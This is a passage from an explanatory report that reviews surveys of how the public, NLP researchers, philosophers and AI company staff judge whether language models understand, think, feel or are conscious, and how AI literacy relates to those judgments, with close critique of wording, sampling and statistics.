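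The words "acts like" make all of these numbers hard to interpret. Someone who is certain that ChatGPT understands nothing can truthfully answer that it acts like it understands, so the 40% doesn't measure how many people believe it understands. "Understands you" could also mean either that the LLM grasps what people type or that it knows what they are like. Most participants probably meant the first, since only 22% said elsewhere in the survey that their LLM ever seems to express empathy. But that comparison is loose, because only half the sample was asked about empathy, and the only possible answers were "yes", "no" and "don't know".

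The survey also leaves out people who don't use LLMs, who may have opinions too. Since 52% of adults were users, about 21% of all adults used an LLM and said it acted like it understood them at least some of the time (0.52 × 0.40).

When the same users compared themselves with the LLMs they use, 49% thought the LLMs were smarter, including 26% who thought they were a lot smarter. Another 18% thought they were about even, and 20% thought the LLMs were less smart. The answers depend on people's opinion of themselves as much as their opinion of AI, so two people who agree about ChatGPT can answer differently if one is more modest. "Smarter" also isn't the same as "understands", though someone who judges understanding by ability might treat them as close.

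When the center repeated this item in May 2026 with 1,163 users, 56% said AI was smarter (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). The report's executive summary gives no new figures for understanding or for thinking and reasoning. The seven-point rise is slightly larger than the six points or so by which samples of these sizes could easily differ by chance. But the two groups of users also differed. The 2025 survey counted anyone who said they "ever" used an LLM, whereas the 2026 report describes people who had used one in the past week (65% of adults). The rise could therefore be due to better models, more regular use, or newcomers who think more highly of AI or less highly of themselves.

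### What people who turn to AI for support say

Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, put a more pointed question to a narrower group. In May 2026, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI for emotional or social purposes. They made up 27% of the online adults it screened, whom it had matched to census data. Participants said how far they agreed with statements about AI:

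| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI understands me as a person | 43% | 22% | 32% |
| AI has the capacity to think and reason | 60% | 16% | 22% |
| AI understands me better than most people | 39% | 20% | 40% |

This wording drops "acts like" and specifies that a person is being understood. Both the question and the group differ from those behind the 40% in January 2025, so the two figures don't show a rise. The more demanding wording probably kept the 43% well below what one might have expected from people who turn to AI for emotional support.

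Other features of the questionnaire probably raised agreement. Before this statement, participants had answered questions about whether they felt emotionally connected to an AI and would feel a loss without it. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. In a different survey from 2023, 71% agreed that they supported regulation to slow AI development and 37% agreed that they opposed it, a total of 108%.

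Of those surveyed, 43% agreed that AI understands them as a person, and 39% agreed that it understands them better than most people do. The figures may be close because nearly everyone who feels understood by AI also thinks it understands them better than most people do. But some people may have agreed with the comparison because they feel that hardly anyone understands them, even if they don't think AI understands them very well. The first statement is the better measure of what people attribute to AI, because answers to the comparison also depend on how well people feel understood by others.

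### What the AIMS surveys add

The finding that one in five US adults thought some existing AI was sentient came from AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience), which surveys users and non-users alike. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, report three waves:

- a main survey in November and December 2021, with 1,232 people
- the same survey in April and May 2023, with 1,169 people
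- a supplement with many new questions from May to July 2023, with 1,099 people

For AIMS, the researchers recruited participants from commercial panels, balanced each sample to the census and removed anyone who failed an attention check. They surveyed new people each time, so the results can show that the average answer changed but not who changed their mind.

In the main surveys, participants rated current AIs on four capacities from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). In the supplement, they rated current LLMs on the same four:

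| Capacity | AIs, 2021 | AIs, 2023 | LLMs, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 62.7 | 67.1 | 57.7 |
| Being rational | 51.4 | 53.8 | 48.0 |
| Experiencing emotions | 34.3 | 36.8 | 32.7 |
| Having feelings | 33.7 | 36.5 | 31.9 |

Ratings for emotions and feelings were higher than the researchers had predicted. They were also much higher than the average of 12 that Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found for ChatGPT on the experience dimension. The intelligence ratings were similar in the two studies, at 59 for ChatGPT in Colombatto, Birch and Fleming's and 57.7 for LLMs' analytical thinking in AIMS.

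A more representative sample might explain the gap on feelings, but there are other possible explanations. The experience items in the ChatGPT study included specific states such as fear, and people are probably more willing to say that an LLM has "feelings" in general than that it is afraid. AIMS is also largely about sentient AI, and Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that a whole survey on the subject could suggest to participants that the researchers take the idea seriously. Researchers could test how much this matters by putting the same few items into a general survey about, say, health and politics.

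The definitions that participants read may also explain why LLMs scored lower than AIs in general. AIMS defined LLMs as algorithms that process text after training on massive datasets, but robots and AIs as "intelligent entities built by humans", which suggests that they can think.

One item in the supplement did mention understanding. LLMs averaged 41.7 for "understanding human values" and 42.2 for upholding them. A system could hardly uphold values it didn't understand, so participants presumably weren't drawing fine distinctions. Averages for the other new items also fell within a fairly narrow range, from 41.1 for self-awareness to 51.4 for being friendly with humans. Many people may have applied one overall impression of LLMs to every item.

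ChatGPT came out between the two main surveys, and all four ratings rose by 2.4 to 4.4 points. These changes are small compared with the disagreement within each year. The published standard errors imply that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 26 to 31 points. Assuming roughly bell-shaped answers, a random person from the 2023 survey would give a higher rating than a random person from the earlier one only about 52% to 55% of the time.

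The rise in attributions of analytical thinking is clearly more than chance. The rises for emotions and feelings are less certain than the paper suggests. It reports p-values below 0.001 for both, but a simple calculation from its standard errors gives about 0.05 for emotions and 0.03 for feelings. The paper's regression may have handled the weights differently.

Other AIMS questions showed no significant change. In 2023, 18.8% said that some existing AI was sentient, 39% weren't sure and 42% said no, much as in 2021. (The 42% comes from the paper's chart. One passage gives 24.2%, which would leave 18% of the sample unaccounted for.) In the supplement, only 10% said that ChatGPT was sentient, about half the share who said so of some existing AI. Naming the system can therefore change answers more than the arrival of ChatGPT did. The project planned to repeat the survey at least every two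 years, and the 2023 ratings are a poor guide to what people think of the far more capable systems of 2026.

### Which groups attribute more

The companion survey has the most detailed breakdown of answers about understanding. The table combines respondents who agreed strongly or somewhat. The last column combines those who thought AI was a lot or a little smarter than they were.

| Group | AI understands me as a person | AI can think and reason | AI is smarter than me |
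|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–44 | 50% | 64% | 57% |
| Aged 45 and over | 27% | 52% | 49% |
| Men | 42% | 62% | 54% |
| Women | 44% | 58% | 56% |
| No four-year degree | 42% | 59% | 59% |
| Four-year degree or more | 45% | 62% | 47% |
| Low sociability | 55% | 65% | 53% |
| High sociability | 34% | 58% | 54% |

With groups of this size, differences of less than about eight points could easily be due to chance.

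**Age** is the best-supported difference, because it appears in separate surveys that asked about different things. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 25.6% of people aged 18 to 35 said some existing AI was sentient, compared with 10.7% of those aged 55 or older. The older group was slightly more likely to be unsure, but that explains only part of the gap. Among those who gave a definite answer, about 40% of the younger group and 18% of the older group said yes.

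The age groups differed on "smarter" mainly because more of the older companion users said they didn't know (21%, compared with 10% of the younger ones). Among those who gave an answer, about 62% of both groups thought AI was smarter. Younger people seem readier to say that AI feels things or understands them, but not that it outperforms them.

The surveys can't show whether this age gap comes from being young or from belonging to a particular generation. It may also reflect who was sampled. About 37% of online adults under 50 use AI for emotional or social purposes, compared with 14% of those aged 65 or over, so the older people in the companion survey are unusual for their age. If they are more open to AI than their peers, the gap in the general public could be even wider.

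**Gender** makes no consistent difference. Among LLM users in January 2025, 30% of women and 20% of men thought LLMs were a lot smarter than they themselves were, a gap only just larger than chance would explain. Among the companion users of 2026, the shares were nearly the same (33% of women and 32% of men). Men and women also gave similar answers about understanding and reasoning.

**Education** matters for some questions. In the companion survey, graduates were 12 points less likely than others to say that AI was smarter than they were, and in 2025 they were more likely to call LLMs a lot less smart than themselves. But the two groups differed by only three points both on whether AI understands them and on whether it can think and reason. They seem to differ more in how they rate their own intelligence than in how they rate AI, since a degree gives people a fairly good reason to think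 they are intelligent.

The evidence for other differences comes only from the companion survey. Republicans and those who lean Republican were more likely than Democrats to feel that AI understands them (51% compared with 40%). People with household incomes of $50,000 to $100,000 were also more likely to feel this (52%) than those who earned less or more (about 40% of each group). It is hard to see why the middle group would stand out, and it doesn't on thinking and reasoning, where agreement rises steadily with income. A survey with dozens of questions and nine ways of dividing the sample will always produce some differences by chance. The political difference is worth testing again in another sample, but the middle-income result probably isn't.

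Even the well-supported differences between groups are small compared with the variation within them. Half of the younger companion users did not agree that AI understands them, and a quarter of the older ones did. Age accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people agreed, and education for about 1% of the variation in whether they thought AI was smarter. Agreement varies much more with how often people use AI. Among the heaviest users, 61% said that it understands them, compared with 14% of the lightest. When the center asked in 2025 about personality traits such as humor, curiosity and empathy, Rainie found that all groups of users viewed these traits in much the same way.

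The Elon and AIMS surveys cover only the United States, and Elon's tables do not break down results by religion. In the Polish survey, 74% attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT. This is higher than the American figures of 67% and 57%, but the surveys also differed in language and in how they recruited participants. To show a national difference, researchers would have to use the same items at the same time with equally representative samples, and check the translation of "understand".

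### Loneliness, anthropomorphism and belief in machine minds

According to Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory, people who lack human company are more likely to see human qualities in other things. The companion survey's published results don't include loneliness scores, but they do group people by sociability. People with low sociability were 21 points more likely than those with high sociability to say that AI understands them as a person. The gap was only seven points for thinking and reasoning, and there was hardly any for "smarter". This fits the theory rather well, because someone who wants company has more use for a companion who understands them than for one who can reason.

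This isn't proof, however, because people with low sociability may spend a lot of time alone and be content. But 49% of them said they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone, compared with 30% of the most sociable, so the measure probably reflects some loneliness. The direction of the effect is also unclear. Of the people with low sociability, 23% would rather talk to AI than to friends or family, compared with 4% of the most sociable. Some may have turned to AI because they had few people to talk to, while others may see fewer people because they like talking to AI. Since everyone in the sample already used AI for emotional or social purposes, the pattern may not hold for people who use it only for practical tasks such as writing emails.

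AIMS included four items from a questionnaire that Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley designed to measure the general tendency to anthropomorphize as a stable trait. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants gave an average of 3.2 for whether the average robot has consciousness, 3.7 for whether the average computer has a mind of its own, and 4.0 for whether the average AI has intentions. The averages didn't change significantly between 2021 and 2023, as one would expect of a stable trait.

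But using these items to predict whether people attribute a mind to ChatGPT is almost asking the same question twice, so a strong correlation would show little except that people are consistent. Measuring the tendency with items about pets, mountains or the weather would be more informative. If people who think the sea has moods also think that ChatGPT understands them, that suggests a general disposition.

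People's views about what is possible should also limit what they attribute to AI, since someone who thinks machines could never have feelings can't consistently think that one already does. In AIMS, 38% said that AI could ever be sentient, 38% weren't sure and 24% said it never could. What people believe others think may matter too. Of those with an opinion, 73% agreed that most people who are important to them think AIs cannot have feelings. Someone who sees feelings in a chatbot may expect ridicule from people close to them, and may be reluctant to admit it even in an anonymous survey.

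People who believe that machine minds are impossible often hold that belief weakly. The same participants also estimated how many years it would take for AI to become sentient, and could answer that it already was or never would be. Only 10% chose "never". Unless many people skipped the question, more than half of the 24% who had ruled out sentient AI in one answer must have given a date for it in the other, or said that it already existed. Researchers testing whether this belief shapes people's judgments of chatbots should therefore ask about it more than once and look separately at those who rule out sentient AI every time.

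## Surveying specialists: what AI researchers and philosophers answer

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that works on getting computers to handle human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the researchers, 51% agreed that language models trained only on text can understand language, and 49% disagreed.

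### What NLP researchers agreed to in 2022

The full statement was easier to accept than the headline suggests. Respondents were asked whether they agreed that some text-only model, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Someone who thought that every model of 2022 understood nothing could still agree if they thought a much bigger one might. The 51% therefore doesn't measure how many researchers thought existing models understood language, and that share was presumably lower. The other 49% took a rather strong position by denying that any amount of text could ever be enough.

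Michael and colleagues left "understand" undefined because some respondents would have objected to any definition. They told people to use the word as they thought the field ought to use it. Many respondents complained in the comments that this made the questions harder, but only 3% to 5% chose the option "question is ill-posed". The survey had no neutral option, and people with even a slight preference had to pick a side, so some of the 51% and the 49% may have been nearly undecided.

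Agreement rose to 67% when the model could also learn from images or other data, such as sensor readings. At least 16% of those who took a side must therefore have thought that such a model could understand language but that a text-only model couldn't. They objected to learning from text alone, not to machines as such. Their view resembles the requirement that a system be connected in the right way to the things it is supposed to understand.

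Only 36% agreed that text-only tests could measure how well a model understands language. At least 15% must therefore have thought that a text-only model could understand language but that such tests couldn't measure how well. Some of them may have agreed with Dr Decode that scores are only indirect evidence. Others may have wanted tests that involve more than text, which is compatible with an ability-based account of understanding.

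Respondents' answers about understanding also correlated with their views on how to do NLP. Those who thought text-only models could understand language were more likely to see recent large models as a significant step towards artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across most tasks (a correlation of 0.42). They were less likely to think that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure (−0.38) or that the field focused too much on making models bigger (−0.35). If text-only models can understand language, researchers who have spent their careers on grammar have more to lose than those who train large models. But these correlations are moderate, and Michael and colleagues warn against sorting individuals into two camps.

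### How the mix of respondents changes the result

Men were more likely than women to agree that text-only models could understand language (58% versus 37%), and researchers in the United States were about twice as likely to agree as those in Europe (61% versus 31%). With gaps this large, the overall percentage depends on who answers the survey.

A poll asking NLP researchers whether language models can understand language could find a majority on either side, depending on how many respondents are American and how many are European. In 2022, 61% of the Americans and 31% of the Europeans agreed that the models can. At those rates, 52% would agree at a conference that is 70% American and 30% European (0.7 × 61 + 0.3 × 31), and 40% would agree at one with the reverse mix (0.3 × 61 + 0.7 × 31).

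Something similar may have happened in the real survey. About 58% of respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional society. If 61% of the Americans agreed, then about 37% of everyone else did, given the total of 51%. Cutting the American share to 35% would lower the total to about 46%. The correction is rough, because the survey targeted people who had recently published at least two papers in the field, and not all ACL members have. The difference is also about as large as the random error in a sample of this size. Still, there is little reason to make much of which side of 50% the result fell on.

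The sample had other gaps. Michael and colleagues counted 327 respondents who met their publication requirement, about 5% of those eligible. Researchers from Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents but 26% of ACL members. Thirty-seven percent of respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter.

It is unclear why men and women differed, especially since gender made no consistent difference in the surveys of the public. Of the women, 65% thought that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, compared with only 42% of the men. People who think this tend to doubt that text-only models can understand, so this disagreement may explain part of the gender gap. The difference between Americans and Europeans could have a similar explanation, but the published results don't include a test of this.

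### What researchers mean by "intelligent"

In a more varied sample of researchers, surveyed two years after the release of ChatGPT, only 29% agreed that current systems based on LLMs are intelligent, and 31% strongly disagreed. About 40% thought that future systems based on similar technology would be intelligent. The survey, reported in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), received complete answers from 303 people in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025.

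This was a question about intelligence, but Højer and colleagues also asked which of 13 criteria were relevant to respondents' use of the word, and which of them current systems lacked. One of the criteria was language understanding, which respondents could define for themselves. The table shows nine of the 13:

| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in current LLM-based systems |
|---|---|---|
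| Generalization | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Language understanding | 57% | 36% |
| Consciousness | 35% | 63% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

The most popular criteria were abilities. Højer and colleagues described generalization as handling new types of data and situations, which is close to what an ability-based account of understanding requires. Only about a third of respondents thought consciousness was relevant, and fewer thought an intelligent system needs a body.

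If researchers judge intelligence by ability, their answers should change as the systems improve. In the survey, 59% said that LLMs lack reasoning, but they answered before LLMs reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that share has probably fallen since. Respondents who think intelligence requires consciousness or a body have less reason to change their minds.

Only 36% of respondents said current systems lack language understanding, which surprised Højer and colleagues, who saw it as a change since the even split of 2022. Opinion may well have changed, but comparing the two results can't show it, because the 2022 statement was about what some text-only model could do in principle, while the later question was about what current systems lack. The later sample also included many people from outside NLP.

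Leaving a box unticked also doesn't mean that a respondent thinks the system has the capacity. About 47% of respondents didn't tick embodiment as something that systems like ChatGPT lack, though ChatGPT has no body. Some of them must have skipped the box because they thought it irrelevant or didn't consider it carefully. The 64% who left "language understanding" unticked probably include people who did the same and others who weren't sure. A simple fix would be to ask about each capacity separately, with the options "has it", "lacks it" and "not sure".

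Answers differed considerably by career stage. About 77% of senior researchers disagreed that current systems are intelligent, whereas about 48% of postdocs and 56% of students agreed that they are. A survey of students alone could have reported that most researchers consider LLMs intelligent. Since only 29% of the whole sample agreed, postdocs and students must have been a fairly small share of it, or junior staff must have been even more sceptical than senior researchers.

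People at different career stages disagree about whether LLMs are intelligent yet, but they mostly chose the same criteria, so they seem to agree about what intelligence is. Senior researchers may be more doubtful than students because they remember disappointing earlier systems, or because students use LLMs more. Age could also explain the difference, since younger members of the public are also readier to attribute mental capacities to AI.

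Answers also varied by field. About 86% of computational linguists and 73% of those who named "AI" as their main field denied that current systems are intelligent. Cognitive scientists were more likely to agree that they are, at about 45%. Human-computer interaction was the only field in which a majority agreed, but it had only eight respondents.

When respondents described their research goals, only 16.2% said they wanted to create technology that would count as intelligent by their own standards. This group was more likely than the rest to think that existing LLMs are intelligent, though the association was modest (0.21 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). They may have taken up this goal because LLMs impressed them, or having the goal may incline them to think the effort is going well. Researchers who study how technology and society interact were more likely to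 strongly disagree that LLMs are intelligent. Their work may have made them dislike the claims made for AI, or they may have chosen it because they already did.

Højer and colleagues also asked researchers which of several animals and machines are intelligent. More researchers said yes for LLM-based chatbots than for amoebas, but fewer than for ants. The public also rated AI systems in general as having less agency than ants.

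The respondents were volunteers who had seen the survey on mailing lists and social media, so they were probably more interested in intelligence than most of their colleagues. Even so, another 86 people started the survey and didn't finish, and many of them left just as the questions about intelligence began. Some who finished objected that they couldn't answer yes or no because intelligence comes in degrees. One respondent rejected the whole concept but had to choose some criteria to continue, and reported choosing them "under duress". The 29% therefore leaves out many of the people who found the question hardest to answer.

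### Philosophers and the Chinese Room

Michael and colleagues modelled their survey on the PhilPapers Surveys, which collect academic philosophers' views on well-known philosophical questions. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey included a question on whether Searle's Chinese Room understands. Of the roughly 1,030 philosophers who answered, 67% accepted or leaned towards the view that it doesn't, 18% accepted or leaned towards the view that it does, and 15% gave some other answer.

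This is about as close to a consensus as philosophers usually get. But the question didn't specify S, the thing that is supposed to understand, so a philosopher who accepts the systems reply should choose "understands" if they take S to be the whole room and "doesn't understand" if they take S to be the man. The organizers assigned this question to only a sixth of participants, so most of the people who answered it had volunteered for extra questions. Only 23% of the 7,685 philosophers in the target group completed the survey.

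The 67% is the share of philosophers who deny that the room understands, though it is easily misread as the share who deny that AI can understand. In the same survey, 39% accepted that some future AI systems are conscious, and 27% rejected it. Only 3% accepted this for the AI systems of 2020. More than twice as many philosophers therefore attributed consciousness to some future AI as attributed understanding to the room. Unless very different people answered the two questions, around a fifth or more must have accepted that a machine could be conscious without accepting that the room understands.

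These philosophers may think that a man with a rule book is a bad analogy for future AI. Someone with a model-based account of understanding could deny that the Chinese room understands, because the rule book only matches shapes, and still say that an LLM understands if it has the right internal representations. Researchers would need to ask philosophers directly about LLMs to find out their views.

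### AI researchers compared with the public

Surveys of specialists have been hard to compare with surveys of the public because the questions differ. But for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues gave both groups the same questions in May 2024, and analysed answers from 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and 825 US adults. The questions were about subjective experience, so they bear on understanding only for people who think understanding requires experience.

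The table gives the median answer in each group:

| Estimated chance that AI with subjective experience... | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| will exist by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| will exist by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| will never exist | 10% | 25% |

Compared with the public, the typical AI researcher was more doubtful that AI had subjective experience in 2024 but less inclined to say it never would. Knowing how current systems work might produce both attitudes, by making ChatGPT look less mysterious and making it harder to name anything a future machine couldn't do. The difference over "never" was statistically significant, but when Dreksler and colleagues combined all the forecasts, they found no significant difference in when the two groups expected such AI to arrive.

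The groups also overlap considerably. The mean estimates for 2024 were 12% for researchers and 16% for the public, far above the medians. Since half the researchers answered 1% or less, the other half must have averaged about 24%. By the same calculation, the upper half of the public averaged roughly 30%. A researcher from the upper half would disagree with most other researchers much more than the typical researcher disagrees with the typical American.

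Some participants answered a different version of the question, giving the year by which the chance of AI having subjective experience would reach 10%, 50% or 90%. The public seemed more confident than the researchers in this version, with a median of 2075 for a 90% chance, compared with 2100. But anyone who thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will never have subjective experience can't consistently name a year by which it is 90% likely. The form didn't allow "never", so these people had to name a year anyway. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the forecasts too early.

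Self-selection is probably less of a problem here than in the survey on intelligence. Only 6.2% of the invited researchers took part, but the invitation didn't mention subjective experience, so strong views on it couldn't have led them to volunteer. Participants also received the equivalent of $50. However, the researchers came from an international list of authors, while the public sample was entirely American, which makes the two groups harder to compare. In 2022, Americans and Europeans in the same field differed by 30 percentage points over understanding. Some of the differences between Dreksler and colleagues' two groups may therefore be due to nationality or education rather than knowledge of AI. Including members of the public from the researchers' own countries would help to separate these explanations.

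The two groups also disagreed about what AI could do without subjective experience. Most of the public thought that an AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Among AI researchers, no task on Dreksler and colleagues' list drew a majority who thought so. This could push the groups apart as AI improves. If an AI becomes a good therapist, people who hold the public's view will have to decide either that it has experiences or that therapy didn't require them, while most AI researchers could accept its success without changing their minds.

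### What employees of an AI company expect

A person's employer may matter as much as their field. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with staff at Anthropic. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

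Both questions are about what AI will be able to do, and neither mentions understanding. Someone with an ability-based account of understanding might think that a system that can make a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry must understand chemistry, but a respondent could expect the discovery and still deny that the system would understand chemistry.

According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, Anthropic surveyed 10,980 US adults and 1,334 staff in August, and the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. Their disagreement is therefore mostly about how fast AI will improve. If people judged understanding only by ability, the staff and the public would probably give similar answers about whether today's systems understand, despite disagreeing so much about 2030.

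Several things could explain why staff expect more. People who think AI will soon transform the world have more reason to apply for a job at Anthropic. Once there, they benefit if the company succeeds, and they work with colleagues who expect it to. They may also have seen AI do more. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of US adults said it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less. Sacher and colleagues also found that staff and US workers linked the share of their own work that AI would do to the level of unemployment in a very similar way. This suggests that the groups reason in much the same way from different experiences of AI, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations.

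A company could separate these explanations by surveying job applicants and then surveying them again a year later, including those it didn't hire. If successful and unsuccessful applicants already expected as much as current staff do, the gap would come mainly from who applies. If only those who were hired raised their expectations, the cause would be something about working there, though it would still be unclear whether that was better information or a stronger motive to believe.

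The AI researchers surveyed in 2024 gave forecasts of subjective experience close to the public's, whereas Anthropic's staff are far from the public on capabilities. The surveys were two years apart and asked about different things, but the "specialists" in them were also different kinds of people. Most researchers who publish conference papers don't build the most advanced systems, and a company's staff presumably includes lawyers and recruiters as well as engineers. Dreksler and colleagues recommend surveying the developers of frontier systems separately.

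### Who is an expert on understanding?

The expertise needed to judge whether AI understands depends on what understanding is. Calling survey respondents "experts" in a headline implies that they know more about this question than other people do.

If understanding is an ability, the experts are the people who test systems on a wide range of cases, perhaps together with people who know the subject being tested. If it requires the right internal representation, the experts are those who study what happens inside the models. About 31% of the NLP researchers in the 2022 survey had recently worked on interpretability and analysis, which includes this kind of research. If understanding requires subjective experience, AI researchers may have no special authority. Dreksler and colleagues point out that they may lack the theoretical frameworks of philosophers of mind, neuroscientists and other consciousness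 specialists. Yet both AI researchers and the public placed technical AI researchers among the people whose views matter most in deciding whether an AI has subjective experience.

Philosophers, by contrast, can explain what would follow if an LLM had a certain kind of representation, but most can't check whether it has one. They didn't need to know anything about LLMs to answer the question about the Chinese Room.

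NLP researchers may also use the word "understand" differently from everyone else. Their field has long called some of its tasks and tests "language understanding", and Højer and colleagues note that critics have called such labels wishful thinking since the 1970s. An NLP researcher who says a model understands may mean only that it does well on those tasks. Readers outside the field are likely to take this as a larger claim.

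The even split in 2022 also limits how much authority these answers carry. If the respondents all meant the same thing by "understand", about half of them were wrong despite their expertise. If they meant different things, many people on both sides could have been right, but the 51% doesn't measure expert opinion on any single question. Michael and colleagues conclude more modestly that NLP researchers shouldn't take either answer for granted when writing for one another.

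Surveys of specialists are still better than guessing their views from the most outspoken ones. Michael and colleagues asked respondents to predict what percentage of their peers would agree with each statement. For understanding, the average guess was 49%, almost exactly right. But respondents guessed that 47% would agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP, when only 17% did. Asking a few researchers what their field thought about scaling would probably have produced the wrong answer.

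Surveys of specialists would be more useful if researchers asked them about what they know from their own work. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, doctors could judge whether its answers stay sound when the details of a case change, and interpretability researchers could judge whether it keeps track of those details internally. Both groups could then say whether the chatbot understands medicine. If they agreed about its answers and internal workings but still disagreed about whether it understands, they would be disagreeing about what "understand" means.

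## Testing the effect of knowledge: technical training and subject expertise

Researchers who want to know whether knowledge changes what people attribute to AI have to distinguish three things that surveys sometimes lump together. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and what they can do, such as an engineer might have. Subject expertise is skill in the field the AI is answering about, such as a doctor uses to check a chatbot's medical advice. People with one may lack the other. Self-rated knowledge is a person's opinion of how much they know, which surveys often record because asking for a rating is quicker than setting a test.

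Test scores and self-descriptions can relate to AI use in opposite ways. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) gave 401 people a 17-question test about AI and asked how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months. People with higher scores reported less use (a correlation of about −0.28), while people who described themselves as readier to adopt new technology reported more (0.17). A survey that relied on self-descriptions could easily have led to the opposite conclusion from one that used a test, although readiness to adopt technology isn't quite the same as self-rated knowledge of AI.

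This may be why studies of AI literacy seem to contradict one another. Warner (2025) surveyed 80 students at the University of Utah using existing AI literacy measures and found that students who scored higher used LLMs more. Tully and colleagues argue that existing measures mostly record whether people *believe* they know a lot about technology. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave survey, acknowledges that its self-reports lack objective validation.

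Even a good test of knowledge can't show that knowledge causes the differences between people who have it and people who don't. In the study of 401 people, those who scored well on the AI test also did much better on a test of history, biology, geography and literature (a correlation of 0.51), and they were more often men. If they had also attributed less understanding to chatbots, the reason could have been their general education. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured. People's judgments may also influence what they learn, since someone who finds chatbots unimpressive may read about how they work to defend that view.

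Randomly choosing who takes a lesson avoids these problems. The people who take it and those who don't should have similar education, curiosity and prior opinions, so any later difference too large for chance must come from the lesson. The comparison group also needs a lesson, of similar length and on a related topic, because otherwise the difference may only reflect the effect of sitting through any lesson. Even then, the result applies only to that lesson, and half an hour of instruction is a poor substitute for a computer science degree.

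### What people who score well on AI tests think of AI

Tully and colleagues ran seven studies, mainly on how willing people are to use AI, and mostly found that people who scored lower on AI literacy were more willing. Before publishing, they asked 36 executives at an insurance company whether to aim AI products at customers with more or less AI literacy, and all 36 said more.

Their explanation is that when AI does something that seems to take a sense of humor or emotions, people who know little about AI are more likely to assume that it has these traits. They then find it magical, feel awe and want to use it. But the studies measured whether people found AI magical, with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and not whether they assumed it had these traits. Someone can find AI magical because they have no idea what is going on inside it, including whether it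 understands anything.

One study measured several opinions at once in 1,000 people. These correlations follow from its published test statistics:

| Opinion of AI | Correlation with AI literacy score |
|---|---|
| AI seems magical | −0.21 |
| AI inspires awe | −0.21 |
| Fear of AI's effect on humanity | −0.11 |
| Willingness to adopt AI | −0.07 |
| AI is capable of tasks such as driving a car or composing a song | +0.15 |

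People with higher AI literacy scores saw less magic in AI but thought it more capable. The first result fits Weizenbaum's prediction that a program's magic crumbles once someone explains it. The second matters more on an ability-based account of understanding, because it would give AI-literate people a reason to attribute *more* understanding to AI. All the correlations are small, however. Literacy accounted for about 4% of the variation in how magical people found AI and 2% in how capable they thought it was. In a sample matched to the US population, the correlation with magic was stronger, at about −0.34.

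The seventh study showed that the kind of task can reverse the result. Half the participants considered tasks that seem to need human traits, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet, and the other half considered tasks that don't, such as checking the outlet's facts. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do each task. With every three extra correct answers on the literacy test, preference for the AI fell by about 0.36 points for tasks that seem to need human traits and rose by about 0.24 points for the others. People with more technical knowledge therefore seem to differ in what they think AI is good for, rather than having a lower opinion of it in general.

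*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the data from the study of past use and found that the average over five kinds of tool hid a large difference between them. For image generators, productivity tools, website builders and health apps, each additional standard deviation of literacy was associated with 32% lower odds of having used a tool. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the odds were only 6% lower, which could easily be due to chance. The link for writing assistants became stronger and partly significant with the original paper's control variables, so Inouzhe Valdes doesn't conclude that the link is zero. But the evidence is weakest for writing assistants, which are the only tools in the study that people can hold a conversation with and the most relevant to attributions of understanding.

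Careless answers could also produce some of these patterns. People who answer a survey at random will do badly on the literacy test and will also claim to have used tools that hardly anyone uses. Their ratings will average near the middle of each scale, so they will appear to find AI more magical than attentive people who reject that idea. The study of past use provides some evidence against this explanation. Careless people should also do badly on its general-knowledge test, but adjusting for that test barely changed the link between AI literacy and use.

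Studies closer to attribution have produced mixed findings on the effect of knowledge. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) found that people with prior knowledge of LLMs and frequent users were both more likely to see AI as conscious, though the two groups may have largely overlapped. Petersen and Almor (2025) asked people how responsible an AI was for its actions. People with less experience of AI held it more responsible when the text described it as an agent rather than an instrument, but people with more experience didn't. Experience seems to have made people less sensitive to the wording, though the result was only modestly significant (p = 0.032). Neither study asked participants about understanding.

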